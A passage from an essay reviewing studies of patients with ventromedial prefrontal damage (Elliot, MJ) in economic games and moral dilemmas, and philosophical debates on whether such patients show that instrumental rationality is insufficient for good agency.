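A more serious problem is that every bet in this game was a good one. A player who invested each time without thinking would have made the same choices as economic man. All 15 patients had previously done badly in the Iowa Gambling Task, where players have to learn which risks to avoid. Shiv and colleagues point out that players knew the odds in their game but not in the Iowa task, and they do not claim that a lack of emotion is useful in general. To show that the patients judged the bets better, the researchers would have needed to include some bad ones.

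Only eight of the 15 patients had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobes. Four had damage to areas that register the state of the body, and three to the amygdala. The orbitofrontal patients invested in 79.4 per cent of rounds, the least of the three groups but still far more than healthy people. So the result probably applies to people like Elliot, but it is not specific to them.

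### Patient MJ

Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, used a game that did include bad bets. On each of 160 turns, players chose red or blue and then staked £1, £2, £5, £10 or £20 on their choice. Each colour had either a 70 or a 30 per cent chance of winning. These chances changed independently every 8 or 16 turns, without notice, so both colours could be good bets or both bad.

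A player in this game needs to find the better colour and also match the stake to its odds. A £20 stake on a colour with a 70 per cent chance gains £8 on average, and the same stake on a colour with a 30 per cent chance loses £8. When both colours are bad, a player should pick either and stake £1.

Healthy people raised their stakes when their colour had been winning, but they also tended to repeat the size of their last bet, even if they had switched colours. They bet less when the colour they had rejected was doing well, although this has no bearing on whether the chosen colour will win.

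MJ, a patient with damage to the vmPFC on both sides, won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy people (average £13.97) or the 16 patients with damage on one side only (average £8.24). He won more because he staked more when his colour was likely to win, and because his previous bet influenced him less. He was not significantly better at choosing colours, and he paid as much attention as healthy people did to the colour he had rejected.

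The results from the 16 other patients suggest that less bias does not necessarily mean better decisions. Their last bet influenced them less than it did healthy people, and the value of the rejected colour hardly affected them, but they won no more money than healthy people. They staked more in general, without matching their stakes to the odds any better. Nine of them did not finish all 160 turns, so their winnings are not quite comparable with those of healthy people.

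MJ was 59, and had injured his brain 29 years earlier when someone attacked him from behind and he fell on railings. He went back to a demanding job and kept it. But he hugged people he didn't know, lost his temper over small things, and found it hard to let others speak. He came to the clinic because his new partner urged him to. He found it especially hard to decide when there were many options, and could take more than half an hour to choose from a menu.

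MJ outplays everyone in a game with two colours and five stakes, but he struggles to decide in a restaurant, much as Elliot did. The game, like the tests Elliot passed, supplied the options and the aim. So it would be wrong to call MJ a rational agent whom the rest of us fail to appreciate.

MJ is also only one person, and not a typical patient, since he performed normally on the Iowa Gambling Task, which vmPFC patients usually fail. Winnings varied so much between healthy players that luck must have played a large part, although his total was about two and a half standard deviations above their average. Manohar and colleagues add that a violent injury can cause widespread damage too fine for a scan to detect, and that MJ had nearly three decades to develop ways of coping.

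### The Allais paradox

The games above measure departures from making the most money. The Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, is a direct violation of the independence axiom. It involves two choices:

- €500,000 for certain (A), or an 89 per cent chance of €500,000, a 10 per cent chance of €2.5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing (B).
- An 11 per cent chance of €500,000 (C), or a 10 per cent chance of €2.5 million (D).

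Most people choose A and D. Let the utility of getting nothing be zero. Choosing A means that u(500,000) is greater than 0.89u(500,000) + 0.10u(2,500,000), or, after subtracting 0.89u(500,000) from both sides:

0.11u(500,000) > 0.10u(2,500,000)

Choosing D implies the reverse. No utility function fits both choices, however cautious the person is. One common explanation is that people expect to feel terrible if they give up a certain fortune and get nothing. In the second choice they would probably have got nothing anyway, so there is less to regret.

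If regret is the cause, people with blunted emotions should be more consistent. Bertoux, Cova and colleagues tested 14 people with the form of frontotemporal dementia that mainly affects behaviour, 13 with Alzheimer's disease and 12 healthy people (*Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox*, 2014). They used 12 pairs of imaginary investments. In one pair, people chose between $10,000 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of $15,000, and later between a 10 per cent chance of $10,000 and a 9 per cent chance of $15,000.

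The people with frontotemporal dementia made the switch Allais described much less often than either of the other groups did. Bertoux and colleagues call it ironic that these patients were more consistent than the healthy people in this respect.

However, someone who picks at random also shows no tendency to switch in one direction. To rule out random picking, the researchers included questions where one investment was plainly better. When the questions involved gains, the patients picked the better investment 75 per cent of the time, about as often as everyone else. When they involved losses, the patients picked it 61 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for healthy people, but this difference was not statistically significant in groups this small.

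These questions were easier than the ones that measured the paradox. On the harder ones, the patients took the riskier investment about half the time, 6.4 times out of 12 for gains and 6.2 out of 12 for losses. Healthy people took it 4.5 times for gains and 7.7 times for losses. The patients may have been weighing the odds without emotion, or they may have been unable to tell the harder options apart.

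A second task gives more reason for doubt. People chose between bets such as an 80 per cent chance of winning $500 with a 20 per cent chance of losing $500, and a 20 per cent chance of winning $2,000 with an 80 per cent chance of losing $2,000. At the stated odds, the first gains $300 on average and the second loses $1,200. The patients chose the second kind 40 per cent of the time, and healthy people 14 per cent. Afterwards, the patients' satisfaction depended on what they had missed about as much as other people's did, so a lack of regret does not obviously explain their consistency either. The researchers suggest that the patients might feel regret but be unable to anticipate it.

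Because the disease also damages other areas, this experiment is weak evidence that losing the vmPFC makes people obey the independence axiom.

### Gains and losses

In a further experiment, patients with damage confined to the vmPFC were more prone than healthy people to the reflection effect, a bias toward playing safe when there is something to gain and gambling when there is something to lose. For example, many people prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but would rather face an even chance of losing $100 than give up $40 for certain.

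Pujara, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage alters relative risk tolerance*, tested five patients who, like Elliot, had damage on both sides and had had a large meningioma removed. They made 76 hypothetical choices between a gamble of this kind and a certain gain or loss of $5 to $95. The patients gambled in 15.8 per cent of the choices about gains, compared with 30.3 per cent for healthy people, and in 69.5 per cent of the choices about losses, compared with 61.0 per cent for healthy people.

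The typical patient would have swapped the chance of winning $100, which is worth $50 on average, for as little as $8.25. Healthy people wanted about $28. Someone who always chose the option with the higher average payoff would have finished with $900. On the same measure, the healthy people finished with $638.50 and the patients with $480. With only five patients, this difference in earnings could be due to chance.

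The patients' choices were orderly, but further from those of Homo economicus than healthy people's were. As the certain gain rose, the patients' likelihood of gambling fell at least as smoothly as healthy people's did. A utility function that bends one way for gains and the other way for losses could fit their choices. But economists usually apply utility to a person's total wealth, and someone who cares about total wealth has no reason to treat a gain and a loss so differently.

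Pujara and colleagues suggest that the patients did not react emotionally to the imagined results of a gamble. A possible gain of $100 would then seem less attractive and a possible loss of $100 less frightening, so the guaranteed amount would have the most influence on their choice. This explanation fits Damasio's theory, but not the popular idea that emotion causes our biases and that a person without it would simply calculate.

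The result also seems to conflict with the coin-toss game, where patients took more risks to gain money. The difference may be that players in that game saw the result of every toss. Not being put off by losses was much of what set the patients apart, and the hypothetical choices involved no actual losses. Messimeris and colleagues mention another study in which vmPFC patients took more risks than healthy people only when they saw results as they went along. On this reading, vmPFC damage removes some emotional influences on choice, and the person ends up closer to economic man or further away depending on whether those influences had made their choices less or more like his.

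### Turning down money

The usual version of Homo economicus also puts his own interests first. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but healthy people often reject very unequal ones.

In Koenigs and Tranel's *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (2007), vmPFC patients responded to offers from 22 proposers, each splitting $10. The patients were more likely than the comparison groups to reject the three most unfair offers, which gave them $3, $2 or $1. They gave up money more readily than healthy people did, and so were less like *Homo economicus*.

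Healthy people with good self-control differ from the average in the opposite direction from the patients. According to *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, people who were better at holding back a response in a laboratory test accepted unequal splits more often, and so made more money. Taking an insulting offer seems to require some restraint, which fits Koenigs and Tranel's conclusion that the patients could not regulate their emotions.

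This sounds odd in people known for feeling too little, but they can also lose their temper when someone frustrates or provokes them, as MJ did at home. Elliot seldom got angry, so he might not have rejected these offers.

Later results have made anger a less certain explanation. Messimeris and colleagues report that the patients were no angrier than healthy people after unfair offers. In another study, patients rejected more unfair offers than other participants when the money was an abstract amount to be paid later, but not when the cash was in front of them.

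An offer of $2 out of $10 is just as insulting whether or not the cash is visible, so patients may place too little value on money they cannot see. That would resemble the weak response to imagined winnings that Pujara and colleagues proposed. Alternatively, the patients may have been angry both times, but seeing the cash was enough to overcome their anger. Under either explanation, they differ from economic man, whose answer would not depend on seeing the money. A more recent study found that vmPFC patients were more willing than healthy people to accept unfair offers, so it is in doubt whether the damage makes people more or less likely to reject them.

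### Guilt and envy as numbers

Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, looked at several games together, using a utility function that allows for dislike of unequal payoffs. In its standard form, a player who gets x while the other gets y has the utility

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures how much the player minds being behind, which the researchers call envy, and β measures how much the player minds being ahead, which they call guilt. At most one of the two terms applies to any split. Economic man has α = β = 0, so his utility is just the money he gets.

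Suppose one person gets $8 of a $10 split and the other gets $2. The person with $8 has a utility of 8 − 6β, compared with 5 from an equal split. If β is 0.6, the $8 is worth 4.4, so this person would rather share equally. If β is 0.1, it is worth 7.4, so the person keeps it. The person with $2 has a utility of 2 − 6α, compared with 0 from rejecting the offer. If α is 0.2, the offer is worth 0.8, so the person accepts it. If α is 0.5, it is worth −1, so the person rejects it.

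Someone with a β of 0.1 and an α of 0.5 would therefore keep the larger share when in charge of the split, and turn down money when somebody else kept the larger share. Such an agent is coherent, but mean rather than purely self-interested. This is how the same patients could be both stingier than healthy people and more willing to reject $2.

Six vmPFC patients played dictator, ultimatum and trust games. They gave away less money than the comparison groups and were less trustworthy. When Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to all the games together, the patients showed significantly less guilt. Their choices were not simply more random, and they had normal expectations of what other people would do. The researchers concluded that the patients are specifically insensitive to guilt.

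"Guilt" in this model is a number, β, that describes how people divide money. A player might have a low β because taking the larger share doesn't feel bad, or because they never think about the other person's payoff. But the finding fits the reports of patients' families, who say the patients show little guilt or empathy, and it brings the patients closer to Homo economicus in one respect. Messimeris and colleagues report that healthy people generally offer more as proposers than they would insist on as responders, while the patients offered only what they would demand.

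### Trusting strangers

In the trust game, an investor decides how much of a sum to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to send back. *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Moretto, Sellitto and di Pellegrino, 2013) tested ten vmPFC patients, ten patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and ten healthy people as investors. The trustee was sometimes a person behind a partition and sometimes a computer that sent back a random amount.

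Healthy people had an average of €9 to invest. They sent €4.74 to the computer but €3.88 to a person, probably because people dislike being betrayed more than they dislike losing the same sum by chance. The vmPFC patients sent €5.53 to the computer and €5.82 to a person. The patients expected no higher returns from people than the other groups did, so they weren't naively optimistic. They seem to have treated sending money to a stranger like any other risky investment.

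As trustees, the frontal-lobe patients returned €4.10 on average and healthy people returned €5.72. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes returned €4.97, which did not differ significantly from either amount.

Moretto and colleagues say the patients behaved more "rationally" than the others, as the standard economic model predicts, because they cared only about their own payoffs. This is partly right. Someone who cares only about money should not mind whether a loss comes from a cheat or a computer. But a trustee with no other concerns should keep everything, and the patients sent back more than a quarter of what they received. An investor who expects strangers to be equally selfish should send nothing, yet the patients invested the most.

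Krajbich and colleagues did not find that patients invested more than other people. Their investors could choose whether to trust but not how much to send, and were told their partners were in another city. If the later result is right, it could help explain how someone like Elliot loses his savings. A person who does not mind the prospect of betrayal is easier to exploit, and Moretto and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why the patients' investments fail.

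The patients do not look selfish in every game. In a public good game, several players can put money into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. Each player earns the most by contributing nothing. In the one study of this game that Messimeris and colleagues found, vmPFC patients were more likely than the comparison group to contribute. In another study, they gave less to strangers, even to people who were suffering. Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, note that traditional economic theory would not predict that people give any money to those in need, so here the patients were again closer to the theory than healthy people were.

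### Sacrificing one person to save several

The patients might also be calculating in their moral judgements. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 short scenarios to six vmPFC patients, 12 patients with other brain damage and 12 healthy people. Some scenarios were not about morality. Others involved causing harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. Another 21 involved more direct and upsetting harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

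Eight of these 21 were easy. With one exception, everyone in all three groups said no to acts like abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it. The other 13 were harder. In one, a person has to decide whether to smother their own baby to save several people. On each of the 13, the vmPFC patients were more likely to say yes than either comparison group.

The patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people. For example, if a healthy person had a one in three chance of saying yes to a dilemma, a patient would have about a seven in ten chance. The groups did not differ significantly on the scenarios about harm at a distance.

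Koenigs and colleagues called the patients' answers utilitarian because they maximized total welfare. They suggested that the patients had no strong emotional reaction to harming someone, and so relied on rules they knew explicitly, such as that saving more lives is better. Manohar and colleagues go further and treat such answers as a possible sign of more rational valuation.

A yes to these dilemmas does not tell us how the person reached it. Suppose people approve of a harmful act when

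v × (lives saved − lives lost) > h

where v is the value they put on a life and h is their aversion to doing the harm themselves. A patient might say yes more often because of a higher v or a lower h. Only the first would mean caring more about the general good.

There is better evidence for a lower h. The patients in the study had severely reduced empathy and guilt, and Messimeris and colleagues cite another study in which skin conductance rose before healthy people approved of such an act, but not before patients did. The scenarios about harm at a distance also suggest a lower h. If the patients had valued lives more, they should have been keener than others to divert the boxcar too, and they were not. However, later work weakens this argument, because it found that patients gave more utilitarian answers whether the harm was direct or not.

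The patients also give strangers less money than the average person does, which makes a higher v unlikely. Edgeworth's utilitarian counts other people's happiness as much as his own, so he would probably not give less than average.

The way patients judge intentions raises a further doubt. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, link vmPFC damage to trouble judging people who mean harm. Messimeris and colleagues describe the general finding as patients relying more on whether harm occurred than on whether anyone intended it. Someone who tries to poison a colleague and fails has done no damage, but a utilitarian still has good reason to condemn the attempt, because such attempts often succeed. A person who overlooks the intention therefore leaves out something that a careful calculation would include.

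The moral dilemmas and the ultimatum game are also hard to explain together. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients chose the better total outcome in the dilemmas and the worse outcome in the game, so a simple loss of emotion cannot account for both. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the dilemmas call for concern about others, which the patients lack, while an unfair offer provokes them personally. The tasks also differ in that the game involved real money, while the dilemmas were hypothetical. We do not know whether the patients would act on their answers in a real dilemma, and Elliot's case is a reason not to assume they would.

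Homo economicus would be indifferent in the boxcar dilemma, because he cares only about his own payoff and gains nothing from saving five strangers instead of one. The patients' answers to these dilemmas can show at most whether they calculate more than other people do, and a weaker aversion to harm explains those answers at least as well.

### Where the patients depart from the model

The patients come closest to economic man when they divide money with strangers, but even then they are not purely selfish. The evidence that they are less biased is weaker and depends heavily on the task. Damasio's own comparison is about how the patients decide, and none of these experiments shows that they do it by listing consequences and adding them up. The half-hour MJ spends over a menu looks more like that strategy than his winning bets do, but economic man would not take that long to order dinner.

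| Task | Patients compared with healthy people | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable coin tosses (Shiv and colleagues) | Closer to the model | Moderate: a large difference, but mixed brain damage and no bad bets |
| Choosing colours and stakes (Manohar and colleagues) | MJ closer; patients with one-sided damage less biased but no richer | Weak: one exceptional patient |
| Allais paradox (Bertoux and colleagues) | Closer | Weak: widespread disease, and random choice could explain part of it |
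| Certain sums against gambles (Pujara and colleagues) | Further away | Moderate: precise damage and similar results in each patient, but only five patients and imaginary money |
| Rejecting unfair offers (Koenigs and Tranel) | Further away | Mixed: depends on how the money appears, and one study found the opposite |
| Giving and repaying money (Krajbich and colleagues; Moretto and colleagues) | Closer | Fairly good: separate studies agree, but the groups are small |
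| Investing in strangers (Moretto and colleagues) | Closer in ignoring betrayal; further away in how much they send | Mixed: an earlier study found no difference |
| Moral dilemmas (Koenigs and colleagues) | Neither, since self-interest is not involved | Good for the answers, weak for the claim that patients calculate more |

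## What kind of failure of practical reason is it?

Writers who use Elliot to show that instrumental rationality is not enough rely on a short argument:

1. Patients like Elliot are instrumentally rational.
2. They are bad agents.
3. So instrumental rationality is not enough to make someone a good agent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a single patient would be enough to establish it. The argument doesn't require that vmPFC damage usually has this effect, so small samples are less of a problem here than elsewhere. But step 1 is ambiguous, because "instrumentally rational" can describe someone who is good at working out means or someone who actually takes them.

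### Knowing the means and taking them

If the phrase refers to skill, Saver and Damasio's tests are good evidence that Elliot had it. The argument then succeeds, but few philosophers have held that skill is enough. Hume thought reasoning moves nobody without a passion. Economists who defend the bare theory care about what people choose, not how well they reason. Broome's hotel guest already shows that a person can know the means and not take them. Elliot is a real case of this gap, which lasted for years even though psychologists had tested him and found him clever. His case matters to anyone who takes a high IQ as proof that a person could cope if he tried, as the officials who refused him benefits seem to have done.

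If the phrase refers to taking the means to one's ends, test scores can't establish step 1. We need to know what Elliot did and what he wanted. If he wanted the client's papers sorted but spent the day reading one of them, he did not take the means to his end. Step 1 is then false and the argument fails, although its conclusion may still be true.

If Elliot no longer cared about the papers, step 1 may be true after all, but then the argument shows only that instrumental rationality is not enough for prudence.

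So a lot depends on what had happened to Elliot's ends, and on where the path from ends to action broke down.

### Did he stop wanting things?

A follower of Hume will look for a missing or weakened desire. If that is the cause, Elliot should fail at tasks he doesn't care about and succeed at those he cares about, and making a task matter more to him should help. Weak desire would be a poor explanation if someone had paid him on the spot for each pile of papers he finished and he had still spent all day reading one letter.

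Elliot's detachment from his own ruin fits the diagnosis, but the way he chose restaurants fits it less well. A man who doesn't care where he eats can go to the nearest place, whereas Elliot drove round town comparing restaurants. A Humean can say that he wanted dinner but had no preference among restaurants, though this doesn't explain why he kept looking.

One can easily make the Humean diagnosis true by definition. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, describes a common view on which anyone who fails to take the means to an end either doesn't really want the end or is mistaken about how to reach it. If that were so, nobody could violate the instrumental principle, judged by their own ends and beliefs. The principle would just describe how people work. Telling someone with a bad tooth that they ought to see a dentist would be a prediction, like saying that a colleague who left an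 hour ago ought to be home by now.

Korsgaard thinks an addict can want heroin, understand that there is good reason not to take it, and still be unable to act on that reason. Similarly, we can't conclude from the unsorted papers alone that Elliot didn't want them sorted. Humeans need separate evidence about his desires, and the available evidence suggests he had plenty. He went into business, married again, and then thought of marrying a third time. At most, he may have lost the desires that keep a person working at dull tasks or towards distant goals.

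### Did he know what he ought to do?

The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks that such patients judge correctly what they ought to do but that the judgement doesn't motivate them. She uses them as evidence against motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least slightly motivated to do it. Suppose Dan finds a wallet and says he ought to return it, but has no motivation to do so. An internalist will say that Dan doesn't mean it, or is only repeating what other people call right. An externalist will say that he may mean it and still not care, just as a person can know the rules of etiquette without caring about them.

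Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argues that internalists face a dilemma. They can weaken their claim to avoid counterexamples, for instance by restricting it to people whose practical reasoning works properly, but then it is hardly interesting. If they keep the strong claim, the patients are "walking counterexamples" to it, because they make normal moral judgements and are not inclined to act on them.

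Michael Cholbi, another philosopher, replied that the patients might be able to reason about morality without believing any of it. A person can see that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, and hold no view on whether either is wrong. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered that such reasoning alone could not tell anyone whether it is wrong to sell human beings. The patients answer such questions as other people do, so they must have some unconditional moral beliefs. Cholbi also thought the patients' behaviour was evidence that they don't believe what they say. Roskies raised an objection much like Korsgaard's about desires, that if we credited people only with beliefs they act on, nobody could act against their own judgement.

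Roskies also proposed that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them, and that in healthy people it connects moral thought to the brain's systems for emotion and motivation. On this account, damage in adulthood cuts the connection but leaves the beliefs intact, while damage in infancy stops the person from learning the concepts at all, which fits the two Iowa patients. Because the connection depends on how the brain happens to work, Roskies concludes that moral beliefs do not motivate anyone by themselves.

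On this account, a patient facing a real decision should be able to say sincerely what he ought to do and yet feel no motivation to do it. But Elliot's best-known remark, made after he had listed his options, was that he still wouldn't know what to do. That is an odd thing to say if he had reached a judgement and lacked only the motivation to act on it.

Whether Elliot reached a judgement may have depended on the question. Fileva and Tresan (2019), in *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, quote his answer about a man who stole milk, bread and cheese because he had no money to support his three starving children. Elliot said that this was wrong as a matter of principle, and that the man should have asked or begged for food. But when Saver and Damasio gave him the dilemma of a husband who could steal a drug to save his dying wife, he was reluctant to choose and they had to press him. Elliot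 only had to assess what the father had already done, whereas the husband still had to decide. The drug dilemma may simply be harder, but the contrast fits Damasio's view that Elliot's reasoning failed at or near the point of choosing.

Other philosophers have defended internalism by questioning what the patients judge. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, argues that the evidence does not show that they are entirely unmotivated. Leary thinks that when patients deliberate, they form weaker judgements about what they ought to do, and so are less motivated to do it. Their standing desires for larger and more immediate rewards then outweigh this motivation. If so, patients should go wrong mainly when something tempts them. That fits the high-paying decks in the Iowa game, and perhaps the occasions when Elliot dropped a task for something more interesting. It doesn't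 fit the afternoon he spent wondering whether to sort papers by date or by size, since neither method is tempting.

Kennett and Fine, in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"* (2008), deny that the evidence shows patients making the relevant judgement, a first-person one about what I ought to do now. Nearly all of Elliot's recorded answers are about other people. Jasser, in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* (2017), adds that patients say what is good, bad or permissible, but no account Jasser had seen used the language of "ought". If Kennett and Fine are right, patients should speak fluently about other people's cases but struggle with their own.

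There is some evidence against this. Fileva and Tresan point out that Elisa Ciaramelli and her colleagues asked vmPFC patients first-person moral questions, and the patients could answer them, though their answers were more utilitarian than other people's. But those dilemmas were imaginary, and a patient who can say what he would do about a runaway trolley may still be unable to say what he should do in his actual situation.

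The debate about internalism is mostly about morality, and most of Elliot's failures were not moral. For example, he needed two hours to get ready for work, which may have wronged his employer but nobody else. Jasser argues that the patients have trouble with norms in general, of prudence as much as morality, and borrows Gary Watson's explanation of psychopaths. Watson holds that valuing something means at least treating it as a standard for correcting oneself. Someone who valued nothing in this way would have no reason to change course when things went badly, which could explain why Elliot did not learn from his disasters.

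Jasser also doubts whether the patients' judgements are sincere, but much of the evidence comes from psychopaths. Jasser cites studies in which psychopaths failed to distinguish harming someone from merely breaking a rule, such as talking in class. Roskies says that vmPFC patients do not seem to have this problem. Elliot's answers about the thief and the psychiatrist were also principled and relevant, so there is little reason to think he didn't mean them.

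### Could he imagine his own future?

Someone deciding whether to order the pesto may remember how it tasted last time, or imagine eating it now. Psychologists call this mental time travel. The person has to actively put themselves in the scene and experience it, not just know facts about the past or future. Gerrans and Kennett (2010), in *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency*, argue that we use this ability whenever we plan a holiday, choose a career or commit ourselves to a marriage. In their view, amnesia destroys the store of experiences that mental time travel draws on, while vmPFC damage leaves people unable to use that store at will.

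If so, patients should do worse with decisions about their own lives than when they advise someone else. Gerrans and Kennett cite a patient of the neuropsychologist Donald Stuss who could no longer work full time. Stuss had her sit in her supervisor's chair and assess herself as if she were the employee opposite. She sensibly recommended a disability pension and no driving. Back in her own chair, she said she would return to work and be as good as ever within a year or two. Fileva and Tresan see only wishful thinking here, which the role-play briefly eased, and the case fits their reading equally well.

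Fileva and Tresan also doubt that Elliot had particular trouble with decisions about himself. Nobody reported that he found it easier to choose restaurants for other people, and he hesitated over the husband's dilemma too. Damasio can explain both by saying that no option felt better to him than any other. Gerrans and Kennett reject that explanation because it leaves out how people choose in light of their own life story. Fileva and Tresan reply that this assumes what Gerrans and Kennett need to prove.

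Fileva and Tresan mainly argue against the claim that nobody can make moral judgements without mental time travel. Their example is H.M., a patient with severe amnesia. He said he was glad that what doctors learned from him had helped others. He also made a moral judgement about himself when he explained that he could not be a neurosurgeon, because blood might spurt onto his glasses and make him harm the patient. Fileva and Tresan add that even if all humans did need mental time travel, we could still conceive of an agent who acted on principle without it.

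Gerrans and Kennett (2019), in *Autonoesis and Moral Agency*, replied that they would be happy to have made a claim about real humans. That claim is also the one that matters for explaining Elliot. H.M. is weak evidence against it because, although he kept his conscience, Fileva and Tresan accept that amnesia makes it very difficult to carry out plans.

*Moral Judgement, Agency and Affect* (2016) argued that Gerrans and Kennett had misinterpreted the research on the vmPFC and overlooked how emotional processes themselves extend over time. Gerrans and Kennett then put more weight on feeling in *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency* (2017), writing that people who cannot "feel the future" cannot imaginatively inhabit it, and that this can damage their agency to varying degrees.

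This is very close to Damasio's theory of somatic markers, but Gerrans and Kennett have a reason to expect patients to choose better for other people than for themselves, and Damasio doesn't. Researchers could test this by asking patients to pick a restaurant for themselves and then one for a friend. The little we know about Elliot slightly favours Damasio.

### Committing to an end

In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) thinks that a person is obliged to take the means to an end only if she is committed to achieving it, and that wanting it is not enough. Her example is exercising to be healthy. A woman who merely wants to be healthy may think about exercising, but she isn't irrational if she stays on the sofa. She has to exercise only if she wills to be healthy, which means setting herself to bring it about, and so to use whatever means it takes.

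Elliot sat down to sort the papers, so he seems to have done more than wish that they were sorted. If he was committed to sorting them, his failure to finish was a failure of instrumental rationality in the strict sense.

If willing an end includes taking the means, a man who doesn't take them isn't willing the end, and so seems to break no rule. Korsgaard answers that the rule is a standard built into willing, and that people can try to will something without fully meeting it. She compares the principles of reason to grammar, which guides English speakers even though they still make mistakes. Elliot's afternoon with the papers seems to have been a similar failure, in which he kept trying to will an end without fully meeting the standard.

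The bankruptcy is different. Elliot had made the building business his end, and he followed the instrumental principle by putting his savings into it. Korsgaard objects to the use of "really" in claims such as "he was irrational because he really wanted security". The instrumental principle does not determine which ends we should have, so anyone who says that security should have come first is appealing to prudence, a further principle that needs its own defence.

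In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) concludes that the instrumental principle cannot be the only requirement of reason. She argues that people have no reason to take the means to an end unless they have a reason to pursue that end, so they are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also ends they are required to have. If she is right, step 1 cannot describe a person for whom the instrumental principle is the only requirement of reason. But most philosophers think the principle does not depend on required ends, and they can leave step 1 as it is.

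Another objection, raised in *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020), is that if adopting an end gave a person reason to take the means, people could create reasons simply by an act of will. Elliot would have acquired a reason to hand over his savings just by deciding to go into business. One reply is that reason forbids only the combination of intending an end and refusing the necessary means. Elliot could then have satisfied the requirement equally well by giving up the business, as his friends and family wanted him to.

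### Plans that settle things

Someone committed to an end must still decide how to reach it, and Elliot got stuck at this step with the papers. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people handle such questions by making plans and treating them as settled. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from the fact that thinking takes time, during which the world may change. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today can concentrate on whether to get it from a library or a bookshop, say, and ignore any option that would stop her from reading it. This saves effort only if she doesn't keep reconsidering the decision.

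In designing an artificial agent, Bratman and his colleagues gave it a filter that discards options incompatible with its plans and an override that lets it reconsider a plan when something important comes up. If the override is too sensitive, the agent deliberates endlessly, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent carries on when it should stop.

Elliot seems to have reconsidered both too much and too little. He could not stop reconsidering how to sort the papers, but repeated warnings did not make him reconsider the partnership. The design describes both mistakes but doesn't explain why one man would make them. Perhaps a good override has to respond to how much is at stake, and Elliot had lost his sense of this. That would explain why deciding whether to sort by date or size could take up an afternoon, while a warning about his life savings made no special impression. Researchers could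 test this idea by giving patients a plan and then both trivial and serious reasons to change it.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He can't say that either matters more. Suppose he decides to stay but later decides to fight. Each decision reflects something he values, so he governs himself at each moment, but Bratman thinks that by switching he governs himself less well over time. Bratman compares a person at different times to people acting together, whose plans have to fit. If Elliot sorts by date at two o'clock and by size at three, he undoes his own work, as two clerks with conflicting plans would undo each other's.

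Bratman admits that one of his arguments for this view is not conclusive. A plan may only need to hold for as long as the person thinks the reasons strongly favour it. Elliot had no strong reason to sort by date rather than size, so on this weaker view he could switch freely. The comparison with people acting together is meant to show what he would lose by switching.

A reviewer of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that these demands go beyond the bare requirement to be consistent about means and ends. Sorting by date was only one way for Elliot to get the papers sorted, so he did not refuse a necessary means when he switched to another method. Someone who keeps switching like this could get nothing done for almost a whole working day and break the bare requirement only when it was nearly too late for any method to work, if at all.

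### Counterexample or failure?

If Elliot had lost the desire for a career and a stable home, he would be a counterexample to the claim that instrumental rationality is enough for prudence, because he could be taking good means to the few things he still wanted. On Leary's diagnosis, a patient who gives in to a quick reward is a similar counterexample, because he is getting what he wants most at the time. Korsgaard would count giving in as a failure of will if he had committed himself to something else.

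On Roskies's account, the kind of failure depends on what the patient judges he ought to do. If he thinks he ought to help a stranger but has no wish to, he may be instrumentally rational and morally bad, which makes him a counterexample. If he thinks he ought to finish the papers because he intends to keep his job, but isn't moved to, he is failing at instrumental rationality.

If Kennett and Fine are right that the patients may never reach a first-person judgement, a patient might never settle on an end. He would then break no rule about means, but only because he had no end for the rule to apply to, and his failure would be one of practical judgement. If Gerrans and Kennett are right, he cannot hold on to his ends over time. Whether that is a failure of instrumental rationality depends on whether we count Bratman's norms of planning as part of it.

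It seems reasonable to include them, since people can rarely get what they want without sticking to a plan. In that case, the unfinished papers are a failure of instrumental rationality, and Elliot's working life does not show that instrumental rationality is insufficient. The bankruptcy may be a better counterexample, because he pursued an end steadily and ruined himself. But his friends and family had warned him about his business partner, so a critic can say that he chose a bad means to a reasonable end.

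## Would a healthy but purely self-interested calculator do well?

Elliot is a poor test of *Homo economicus*, because a man who spends all day reading one letter may not be pursuing his goals effectively. A healthy *Homo economicus* would finish what he starts, know when to stop deliberating, and want only what is good for himself. The economist Amartya Sen argued that such a man would still be a fool, and other writers have argued that he would not get what he wants.

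### Egoism by definition

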